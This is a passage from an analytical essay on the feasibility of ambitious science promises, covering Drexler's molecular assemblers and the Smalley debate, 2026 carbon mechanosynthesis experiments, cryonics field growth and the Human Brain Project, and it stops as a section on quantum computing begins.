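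He took the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he imagined "assemblers" that could build almost anything. According to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he envisioned manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality and the colonisation of the solar system. He also warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth. One such disaster, in which runaway machines consume the living world, became famous as "grey goo".

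*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, supplied the detailed engineering. By then he was describing a factory that would fit on a desk. Computers would control it, conveyors would carry parts, and arms of various sizes would join small parts into larger ones. The smallest arms would do the chemistry, which Drexler called mechanosynthesis.

In a flask, molecules collide at random, so a chemist has to rely on one part of a molecule being more reactive than the rest. An arm could instead bring a reactive molecule to one site and keep it away from the others. In one of Drexler's examples, a tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond and pushes it into a strained bond on the workpiece. Twisting the tool by 90 degrees then breaks half of the double bond, and pulling it away breaks the other half, leaving the carbon behind.

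Drexler expected such factories to be very productive because small parts travel shorter distances. An arm a millionth of the usual size, moving at the same speed, finishes each stroke in a millionth of the time. He calculated that an arm could carry out about a million chemical steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1. Although others could check his calculations, nobody could build the parts.

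### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining, but Drexler popularised it as a name for building with assemblers. By the late 1990s many chemists, physicists and materials scientists were using it for work on anything between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate and expand such research across US federal agencies. He asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel, and the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. Federal spending on this research rose from about $270 million in 2000 to about $460 million the next year.

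Drexler's vision helped create enthusiasm for this programme, though nobody can say how much of the funding resulted from it. The government's 1999 brochure for the public was titled *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*. Richard Smalley of Rice University, one of the initiative's leading campaigners, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He later told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him started in nanotechnology.

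The grants went mostly to catalysts, coatings, carbon nanotubes, electronic materials and other projects that laboratories could begin at once. Some of this research was new and some was older work under a new label. A definition based on size made relabelling easy, because a chemist who had studied catalyst particles for years could call the work nanotechnology without changing the experiment. Drexler wrote in 2003 that the word had come to cover "diverse current activities", and that he now called his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to limit the confusion.

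In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law that gave the initiative a statutory basis and authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The House of Representatives had earlier passed a version that called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Smalley, but not Drexler, attended the signing at the White House.

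Officials had practical and political reasons to leave Drexler out. He had designs and calculations but no experiments for them to fund. People also associated him with grey goo, so officials seeking public money for better coatings had little to gain from including him. The computer scientist Bill Joy had warned about self-replicating machines in *Wired* in April 2000, and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* was about a swarm of them.

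### Smalley and Drexler, 2001 to 2003

Smalley made two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He called the first the "fat fingers" problem. Several atoms near the site of a reaction move at once, and he argued that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each one. The fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they would not all fit. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom might bond to the finger holding it, so the assembler could not release it in the right place.

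Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed gripping individual atoms, and that since 1981 he had described how machines could position whole reactive molecules. He argued that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, could carry out precise chemistry without such fingers. He accused Smalley of attacking a straw man and asked him to support an independent scientific review. He ended by quoting Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

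*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the letter and three others that December, two days before Bush signed the law. In his answer Smalley apologised for any misrepresentation but did not withdraw the objection. He argued that a reactive molecule contains several atoms that need controlling, so positioning whole molecules would take more fingers than positioning single atoms. He agreed that an assembler that worked like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would detect errors.

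He then argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and can't build anything that water would destroy. Biology makes wood and bone, but it can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that relied on biological chemistry would have the same limits, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler to explain what that chemistry was.

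Smalley had stated part of this argument too strongly. In 1984, Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov at MIT had already shown that some enzymes work in organic liquids containing almost no water. But those enzymes still couldn't make silicon, so the finding did not answer his objection to assemblers.

Drexler answered that he had mentioned enzymes only to show that precise chemistry doesn't need fingers, and that his factories would contain none. In what he called machine-phase chemistry, conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, as liquid and random motion do in a flask. The atoms in a reacting molecule are already held in place by bonds to their neighbours, and groups of atoms fixed near the site could imitate the helpful effects of a solvent. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the position, the molecule or its surroundings, or choose something else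 to build. He proposed that chemists begin with self-assembled machines working in liquid, use them to gain limited control over position, and then build machines with greater control.

In the last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. The atoms have to follow a particular path, and a few simple arm movements can't guide them along it. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Doing better, he argued, would require a tool much like an enzyme, which would have to work in a liquid. Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as implicit agreement.

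That last inference was poor, because someone who can't yet build something has not conceded that it is impossible. Many readers of *Perceptrons* had made the same mistake about training neural networks. Drexler also overreached when he wrote that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny". Few chemists had tried to refute it in detail and nobody had tested the central steps, so the lack of a refutation was weak evidence that the analysis was right.

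### Chemistry, fear and funding

The letters mixed arguments about chemistry with arguments about politics. The disputes over fingers, release, water and the number of reliable reactions were about what is physically possible, and experiments could settle at least some of them. Smalley's closing complaint was political. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He had spoken to about 700 school pupils near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of the essays assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of their writers were deeply worried.

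Smalley had a reason to want molecular manufacturing to be impossible. Baum reports that Smalley thought talk of danger threatened public support for nanotechnology, and a proof of impossibility would have removed the danger. That motive doesn't make his chemistry wrong, but whether an idea frightens children has no bearing on whether it would work.

Drexler also made political arguments, claiming that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament" and that false reassurance would eventually bring a public backlash against Smalley's colleagues. He chaired the Foresight Institute, which existed to prepare society for such technologies, so his own position also depended on the technologies being possible.

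Neither man could have won on the evidence available, though neither used all of it. In May 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka had reported that they could press a microscope tip against a silicon surface, pull out a chosen atom and put one back in the gap. This was a simple case of a tool breaking and forming strong bonds by force alone. It was evidence against the broadest version of the sticky-fingers objection, but it was far from building a product.

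### The 2006 review

Drexler got the independent review he had asked for indirectly. The 2003 law required the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to judge whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for making materials and devices. The council's committee held a workshop in February 2005 and decided to consider more complex manufacturing systems as well. It published its findings in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a longer report on the initiative.

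The legal question was easy to answer, because manufacturers were already using self-assembly to make membranes and simple medical sensors. The committee added that simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. Each added part brings another chance of error, so beyond some level of complexity almost none of the products will work.

The committee found that the technical arguments for Drexler's proposals "make use of accepted scientific knowledge", so it did not support the view that the proposals broke known laws. But nobody had demonstrated many of the key concepts experimentally, which made feasibility hard to evaluate. The committee said nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such systems could perform, their error rates, their speed, their energy efficiency or the best research path. It also pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable once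 it existed without showing how to make it.

The committee compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and with studies of space elevators. Engineers eventually built the rockets but have not built a space elevator, so the comparison left the outcome open. The committee recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. It suggested that researchers identify a few basic steps on which the long-term goals depended, and run small studies that would be useful in themselves.

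Both advocates and critics could quote the committee, advocates for its phrase about accepted science and critics for its doubts about performance. In terms of the four meanings of feasibility, the committee found no physical barrier, no known route and no basis for a date. This was a better answer than the SENS Challenge had produced the same year, because the committee named the missing evidence and the kind of work that would supply it.

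The US government did not follow it with a large programme. In 2008 a British research council gave Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who had publicly argued against parts of Drexler's scheme, a fellowship to attempt mechanosynthesis. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of the Nottingham group's work. At 5 kelvin (−268 °C) the group used only the force of a microscope tip to flip a tilted pair of silicon atoms from one position to the other. In hundreds of attempts on the surface in its natural arrangement, they never flipped one pair without disturbing another. They also failed to place hydrogen atoms on silicon, which two other groups achieved in 2017. Force alone could rearrange strong bonds, as Drexler had said, but Smalley had reason to worry about the neighbouring atoms.

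### Carbon placed by position

In May 2026, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported the clearest test of the idea. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports, paid for the research. The results appear in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had worked on the theory of such tools since the early 2000s.

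A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and maps it by measuring the tiny current that crosses the gap. The tip is awkward as a chemical tool because the operator rarely knows the exact arrangement of its last few atoms, which can shift during use. CBN reversed the setup by moving the workpiece, a silicon chip with a flat end. The surface below holds many copies of one tall molecule, each of which can act as both the microscope's tip and the chemical tool.

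The tool molecule has three legs that grip the surface, a rigid cage, and a pair of carbon atoms on top under a protective iodine atom. A coating of hydrogen makes the silicon workpiece unreactive. Cowie and colleagues use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, leaving two neighbouring silicon atoms ready to bond. They also use voltage to knock the iodine off the tool, and they line up the exposed carbon pair with the gap between those silicon atoms.

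Then they set the voltage to zero and bring the two surfaces together, going 50 picometres further on each approach, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair. After each approach they take an image to check for changes. Eventually the carbon bonds to the silicon. When the surfaces move apart, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the pair tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom. The team then moves to a fresh tool molecule to inspect the result and make the next transfer.

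Repeating this process nine times produced an X-shaped pattern of 18 carbon atoms. In a harder test, the team placed two carbon pairs side by side and then added another pair to each, making two chains of four carbons.

| Transfer | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair on silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
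| Third pair, extending one of them | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Fourth pair, extending the other | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance that the whole sequence will work the first time. The last step had only 32 attempts, so the true figure could easily be 60% or 80%. The counts cover only the transfers, not the work of finding an upright tool and preparing the site. In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead of delivering its carbon.

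### The objections after the experiments

The transfers show that the fat-fingers objection does not hold for these reactions. The tool holds the carbon pair by a single bond, and no other manipulator steers it. Its own bonds and the prepared surface guide the rest of the reaction, as Drexler had said they could. The sticky-fingers objection also fails here, because the tool usually releases the pair.

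Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond holding the carbon to the tool is slightly stronger than the new bond to the silicon, at 5.200 against 5.139 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single atoms). From those figures alone, one would expect the tool to keep its carbon a little more often than it gives it up. In the experiments, however, the tool's bond nearly always broke first. The National Research Council committee had been right to ask for demonstrations, since theory alone would not have settled whether the tool would release its carbon.

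Smalley was also wrong to require water, since the chemistry took place on dry surfaces in a vacuum. But he had asked whether dry chemistry could match the variety of enzymes, and the experiments don't show that it can. So far CBN's tools can perform only a few operations: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and attaching a carbon pair to silicon or to another carbon pair.

Smalley was also right that pushing molecules together is not enough. In June 2026 the company published a companion study, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), which used the same tool on silicon without the hydrogen coating. The tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%) and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The surroundings had to guide the reaction, as Smalley had insisted, but a patterned layer of hydrogen could do this without an enzyme or a liquid.

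Blue and colleagues also succeeded with a different tool. They replaced a germanium atom in the molecule's cage with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C), the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms.

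Error rates are a much bigger obstacle to making anything useful. Suppose a product needs 100 transfers in a row and each has a 93% chance of success, as the first one did. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about one in 1,400.

| Chance that each transfer works | All of 4 work | All of 100 work | All of 10,000 work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 75% | 0.07% | Practically never |
| 99% | 96% | 37% | Practically never |
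| 99.99% | 99.96% | 99% | 37% |
| 99.9999% | Nearly always | 99.99% | 99% |

Ten thousand transfers of two carbon atoms each would make a diamond cube only about 5 nanometres across. Blue and colleagues' silicon-removing tool succeeded 100 times in a row, but even that does not show that it is reliable enough, because its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

With error correction that could detect and undo every failure, a 93% success rate would be good enough, and 100 transfers would take about 108 attempts on average. CBN's method is promising here because the operators look at the site after every step. Blue and colleagues reported a first correction, in which they spotted and removed a stray silicon atom. A misplaced carbon pair would probably be harder to remove, since by their figures a carbon-silicon bond is about twice as strong as a silicon-silicon bond.

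Speed and scale remain unsolved problems. Each transfer requires a series of approaches and images, then a new tool molecule, and one microscope makes one transfer at a time. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one machine placing two at a time would need roughly 800 million years to assemble it, even at the million steps a second that Drexler hoped for. A trillion such machines could do it in about seven hours, but somebody would have to build them first, presumably with other machines of the same kind. Smalley made a similar calculation in 2001, and it is the reason people keep discussing self-replication, or at least factories that make factories. CBN has published nothing close to a machine that builds part of another machine.

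### How strong is the evidence?

All these results come from one company that holds patents on the method. Blue and colleagues declare a financial interest and say the underlying data are the company's intellectual property, though academics can request some of them. No other laboratory has reported repeating the transfers.

Identifying the products depends heavily on images, which Alonso Perez and colleagues warn can mislead. In 2013 and 2014 several groups, including theirs, published microscope images that seemed to show the weak hydrogen bonds between molecules. Other researchers then found the same bright lines where no bond existed. The flexible molecule at the end of the microscope's tip had produced them. The Nottingham group conclude that the most misleading images are often the ones that confirm what the researchers expected.

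Cowie and colleagues have other evidence for the single carbon pairs. The tool's appearance changes in a repeatable way after each transfer, and simulated images match the real ones. *Electron-Induced Formation of C₂ on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (MacLean, Savoie and colleagues, 2026) describes how CBN researchers also made the same structure by letting simple gases settle on silicon and removing the hydrogen with electrons. The evidence for the four-carbon chain is weaker. Nobody had reported the chain before, and the simulated image contains a detail missing from the real one. The team attributes this difference to limited resolution.

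An earlier CBN paper, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, introduced the method by removing single hydrogen atoms. It worked in 27 of 28 trials, according to *Mechanosynthesis*, a review of the whole series by Biostasis, a publication about preserving people at low temperatures. Biostasis concludes that the experiments give Drexler "substantial support" on the central point and turn the finger problems into design problems. The publication has an interest in the outcome because it hopes molecular machines will one day repair preserved people. It still acknowledges what is missing, including reloadable tools, parallel operation and independent replication.

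Other reactions have been few. In *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, Posch (2026) wrote on the engineering site Hackaday that the work was a step closer to molecular assemblers but not yet the leap. Alonso Perez and colleagues, writing in September 2026, do not discuss CBN's results but ask how near AI-run microscopes could come to Drexler's factory. Other groups have already automated thousands of atom movements in a row and used machine learning to guide individual molecules. But Alonso Perez and colleagues write that anything "even remotely resembling" atomically precise manufacturing would also need a system that recognises what it is looking at and decides what to do next. Specialists who can move single atoms are now discussing the nanofactory as a distant engineering problem, a friendlier reception than Drexler had in 2003.

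### Did the advocates hold their own field back?

If the basic chemistry was sound, the field's slow growth needs an explanation. Luke Muehlhauser offered one in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics to find lessons for the young field of AI safety. Cryonicists store people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, hoping that doctors in the distant future can revive them. By 2017, after roughly fifty years, they had stored only about 250 people.

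Muehlhauser noticed the same three problems in both fields. Advocates sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, which annoyed scientists who thought their own research deserved the attention more. They also wrote dismissively about the neighbouring sciences, chemistry in one case and cryobiology (the study of life at low temperatures) in the other. Those sciences, the most likely source of recruits and money, then shut the advocates out.

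The exclusion was most explicit in cryonics. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology amended its by-laws so that it could refuse or expel people who took part in freezing the dead for later revival, a clear case of boundary work. According to the history that Muehlhauser used, cryobiologists also passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for promotion within their societies, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and urged California's funeral regulator to shut cryonicists down. Muehlhauser points out that a cryonicist wrote that history, so it may be one-sided.

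Drexler's case fits this account less neatly. His first technical paper appeared five years before his popular book, *Engines of Creation*, though the full engineering analysis came six years after it. The book also drew at least one very useful reader, Smalley, into nanotechnology. It later helped turn him into an opponent, because it had spread a fear of replicators that he thought would lose his field its funding. Both sides expressed plenty of scorn in the 2003 letters.

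Chemists did exclude Drexler, but not through a formal by-law. The initiative's planners left him out, and the final law replaced the question he wanted answered with an easier one. This may have mattered a good deal, because with a modest budget for the experiments that the National Research Council committee recommended, somebody might have tested the finger objections well before 2026. It is hard to say how much earlier, because CBN had to design and synthesise its tool molecules and develop its own form of microscopy.

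Muehlhauser himself wrote that the "questionable feasibility" of both fields' basic claims might entirely explain their slow growth, and that he was very uncertain whether the other factors had made much difference. His doubt is reasonable. If scientists shunned these fields because they thought the claims implausible, then their hostility and the lack of funding both came from the same judgement. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, and these two are not independent. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on preserving patients until molecular machines can repair them, and Freitas has written a book on how to revive them.

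Open Philanthropy had also reviewed atomically precise manufacturing in 2015, as a possible source of catastrophic risk, and could not settle whether it was feasible. A funder in that position can either wait or pay for a small experiment, as the 2006 committee described. Molecular manufacturing offered such experiments, and CBN's results have greatly narrowed one part of the argument. Cryonics is harder to test this way. Its advocates do not claim that anyone can revive a patient today, so a failure with present methods would not refute their promise about the medicine of the distant future.

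## The Human Brain Project: a promise that a funder turned into a programme

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference in Oxford that he was going to simulate the human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and if it worked he would send a hologram to address the conference in 2019. His promise attracted far more public money than Drexler's. In 2013 the European Commission chose it as the basis of the Human Brain Project (HBP), one of the largest research programmes the European Union has ever funded. *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) pointed out that, ten years after Markram's talk, there was no simulated brain.

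Markram was a respected experimenter who had been the first to record from two living neurons at once. Since 2005 he had run the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), which used an IBM supercomputer to model about 10,000 neurons from a rat's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A few months after the Oxford talk, an IBM researcher, Dharmendra Modha, announced a program that simulated a cat's brain, and Markram attacked the claim in an open letter to the company, according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* Modha's simulated neurons were much simpler than real ones. It was fair to ask how much detail a simulation needs, but Markram hadn't answered that question in his own plan either.

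### What a simulation would have needed

Most of Markram's critics were more concerned with whether anyone knew how to simulate a brain than with whether physics allowed it. A simulation would need a map of the brain's wiring, data on the properties of its cells and enough computing power.

In 2009 the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, was the only animal with a complete wiring map, or connectome. Researchers had published the map in 1986 after slicing worms thinly, photographing the slices through an electron microscope and tracing each neuron by hand. Such a map shows where neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how each cell responds to a signal, and in 2009 nobody could yet simulate the worm faithfully.

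Computing power was the smallest problem. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating one mouse neuron in simplified form takes 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second. At that rate, a human brain would need about 26,000 to 340,000 trillion calculations a second. The fastest computer of 2009 managed under 2,000 trillion, but supercomputers passed the upper figure in 2020. Markram needed far more, because he wanted to model each cell's branches and electrical channels.

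He planned to work around the missing wiring data by measuring tissue samples, working out statistical rules from them and having a computer generate a plausible circuit. In 2015 he and his colleagues published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons built this way, and its activity resembled that of real tissue. But Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part in the HBP's first phase, points out that much simpler models produce similar patterns (Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*). The resemblance therefore couldn't show that the simulation's details were right or necessary.

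### A competition that rewarded large claims

In 2009 the Commission's directorate for digital technology began setting up a competition for "flagship" projects, each worth at least €1 billion over ten years. Officials feared that Europe was falling behind the United States in computing. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that they seem to have examined the brain proposal's feasibility less closely than its potential economic and political benefits. Christoph Ebell, who later became the HBP's executive director, described to the magazine how the claims grew. Someone in a meeting asks for a more exciting write-up, the applicants promise more, and soon everyone, "even the scientists", is repeating it.

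Reviewers of ordinary grants tend to mark down very novel proposals, but this competition called for bold ones and had no smaller award for a modest plan. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge who was not part of the HBP, doubts that the project would have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

A jury of 25, including at least one neuroscientist and members from other fields, chose among six finalists. In January 2013 the Commission announced two winners, the HBP and a project to find uses for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The Commission never named the jurors, saying it wanted to protect them from repercussions, so outsiders couldn't find out how much the jury had relied on the ten-year claim.

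*Flagship Afterthoughts* (Frégnac, 2023) reports that most participants were convinced from the start that a full simulation was unlikely within ten years, and that most probably did not think they had to deliver one. Markram himself had told *Science* in 2011 that he was building "a facility to build brain models", and that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped. The grant proposal promised to build computing infrastructure first, and only "ultimately" to emulate what the brain can do. According to Frégnac, the contract that followed put even more weight on databases and supercomputers.

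In the promise-requirement cycle, a vague promise usually becomes a set of strict requirements. But the requirements in the Human Brain Project's contract were less demanding than the public promise, so the project could meet them without simulating a brain.

### The revolt of 2014

In 2011, before the project began, theorists quarrelled with Markram over its scientific plan. Two of Europe's main groups in theoretical neuroscience, Germany's Bernstein centres and the Gatsby unit in London, were the first to pull out.

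In 2014 the HBP's three-man executive committee (Markram, Richard Frackowiak and Karlheinz Meier) drew up a plan for the next phase. The plan dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and thought, from the core programme, along with eighteen laboratories. Markram later said there had been a dispute over how to divide the money.

On 7 July 2014, 154 neuroscientists sent the Commission a protest letter, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). More than 800 people eventually signed it. Zachary Mainen and Alexandre Pouget coordinated the letter, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). The signatories said that the HBP was too narrow and badly governed. They asked for a transparent review and, if that failed, for the money to go to neuroscience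 more broadly, preferably as grants to individual researchers. If the Commission refused, they would not apply for the HBP's partner projects. The signatories included May-Britt and Edvard Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October.

Many signatories stood to gain from more individual grants. They were also the people the HBP expected to use its tools, so a boycott was a serious threat. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, Mainen explained that he also wanted the public to know that the HBP did not represent neuroscience research. This was boundary work by scientists who feared sharing the blame for a promise they had not made.

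The HBP said it was "saddened" by the letter and invited the signatories to talks, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. The Commission was confident that its planned evaluation would deal with the complaints, but agreed to examine the project's management (Science|Business' *Human brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014)).

That autumn the HBP's board set up a mediation committee of 27 under Wolfgang Marquardt, who ran the Jülich research centre in Germany. All but two members sided with the critics on almost every point. The committee reported in March 2015 that the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and had lost scientific credibility as a result. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) lists the committee's scientific recommendations: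 the HBP should choose concrete goals it could reach in the time available, do fewer things, bring back cognitive neuroscience, open part of its budget to outsiders and describe its aims faithfully.

The mediators found that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board, which divided the money among 112 institutions, and that several board members' own projects benefited from its decisions. Markram also belonged to all the advisory boards he reported to.

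The board had already voted on 26 February to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). Markram lost his place in the leadership, and in 2016 Katrin Amunts of Jülich became scientific director. Cognitive neuroscience returned, with a planned budget of €8.9 million over two years (Human Brain Project's *Guide for Applicants* (2015)).

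The United States had faced similar complaints about its BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in April 2013. The National Institute of Mental Health put the programme on hold while a panel of 15 specialists consulted neuroscientists in public workshops for a year. They settled on new tools for measuring and stimulating the brain, and many teams competed to build them. The initiative had no single vision for people to revolt against, and its first products were instruments that laboratories could test.

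### What €607 million paid for

The Commission announced the HBP as a project of about €1.19 billion, but it received €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. According to the open letter, the Commission planned to provide about €50 million a year in the main phase, with the same amount for partner projects coming largely from national funders. Over ten years, that would have been about €500 million from each side. The EU paid about four-fifths of its share, while all other contributors together provided about €200 million.

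The project ended in September 2023 with more than 3,000 publications. Its atlas maps over 200 brain areas, using post-mortem brains from several people to account for individual differences. EBRAINS, its online platform, gives researchers data, software and access to supercomputers, and had about 8,500 returning users by the end. HBP scientists also built models of individual epilepsy patients' brains to estimate where their seizures begin. A trial with 356 patients in France was testing whether these models improve surgery, but it had not reported results by July 2024.

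Nobody had simulated a human brain, and the HBP no longer wanted to build a complete replica. Its closing position paper, later published as *The coming decade of digital brain research*, said that a full replica was "neither achievable" nor of clear practical use, according to Frégnac. On its website, the HBP restated its 2012 goal, to "lay the technical foundation" for computer-based brain research, and said it had met that goal.

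The HBP's proposal had promised infrastructure all along, while Markram's talks promised a brain. The project therefore did not invent the easier goal afterwards, although it can look that way. Pipa and colleagues, whose assessment the Commission published, judged the HBP mainly as infrastructure and rated it highly. They report that it exceeded 9 of the 15 performance indicators it had set itself. Frégnac objects that its goals changed along the way and that the Commission often replaced the reviewers between phases, so nobody measured the whole project against a fixed standard.

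### Useful tools, and what else the money could have bought

Defenders say the tools were the real product. They argue that brain research was fragmented, that few groups could combine their data, and that somebody had to build shared systems before anyone could attempt larger models. Alain Destexhe, a founding member, stresses that the HBP and Markram's Blue Brain differed greatly in scope (Destexhe (2021), in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*). In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, calls EBRAINS valuable and says big science need not always be about moonshots. In March 2023, the Commission turned down a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, but it granted that amount the following January.

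Critics reply that the tools could have cost less and that they took money from other research. Frégnac wrote in 2021 that the HBP had taken most of the EU-level funding for brain science. He also says it encouraged officials, including some in France, to think laboratories already had enough data and needed fewer new experiments. The €406 million from the EU would have paid for about 160 of the European Research Council's large five-year grants, at €2.5 million each.

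Without the HBP, though, that money might not have gone to neuroscience. It came from a technology directorate that wanted to help European industry and might have funded robots or microchips instead. The displacement is easier to see among medium-sized projects that combined neuroscience and computing. The same EU programme had funded several of these, and Frégnac says they lost their identity when they merged into the HBP.

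The graphene project received similar terms from the same competition and avoided this kind of trouble. According to its own final report, it delivered 60–70% of the applications it had promised. Its great advantage was that laboratories could already make graphene, so the task was to find uses for it. The HBP had no equivalent starting point, and a jury that compared how the projects planned to reach their goals, as well as the goals themselves, could have seen that in 2013.

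### Brain emulation now

Others have continued to pursue the original goal, which Zanichelli and colleagues call emulation to distinguish it from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up.

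By their count, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The table shows how far these people and their colleagues in neuroscience had got by autumn 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recorded at once, neuron by neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in several worms | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
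| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients |

Researchers published the first complete map of an adult fly's brain in 2024. In 2025 others mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with about 523 million connections. Models based on the fly's wiring have correctly predicted how some neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. These models use very simple neurons, so much of the detail that Markram wanted was unnecessary, at least for these behaviours.

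The cost of mapping a neuron has also fallen, from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The actual cost today would probably be higher, since mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Recording brain activity is harder to scale up than imaging, because researchers can take years to image a dead brain but have to record from a living one. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording across a whole mammal's brain to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Emulating a mouse would therefore require inferring how cells behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They propose learning to do this in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can check the inferences,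 while improving the technology for mice.

Their milestones set different criteria for success from Markram's. A model should predict brain activity in data withheld from it by its builders, respond correctly when experimenters switch particular neurons on or off, and make a simulated body behave like the animal's. They define a "whole brain" as at least 90% of its neurons. Their strategy sets no deadline for a human brain, whereas Blue Brain had moved its official end point to 2050 by the time Frégnac wrote in 2021.

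Zanichelli and colleagues are also advocates who want to attract recruits and call for reliable long-term funding for new research organisations and start-ups. They admit that the field has no agreed standard for judging an emulation and does not know which biological details matter. The worm is a good test of their approach. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for about forty years, but their models still reproduce only particular behaviours. A funder could reasonably ask for a faithful emulation of the worm before paying $7 billion to map a mouse brain.

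## Quantum computing: claims checked against published thresholds

Brain emulation has no agreed standard for success, but quantum computing has had one since the late 1990s, when theorists proved that a quantum computer can work if its parts fail rarely enough. Theorists have also calculated the highest tolerable failure rate, so outsiders can compare a company's results with it.

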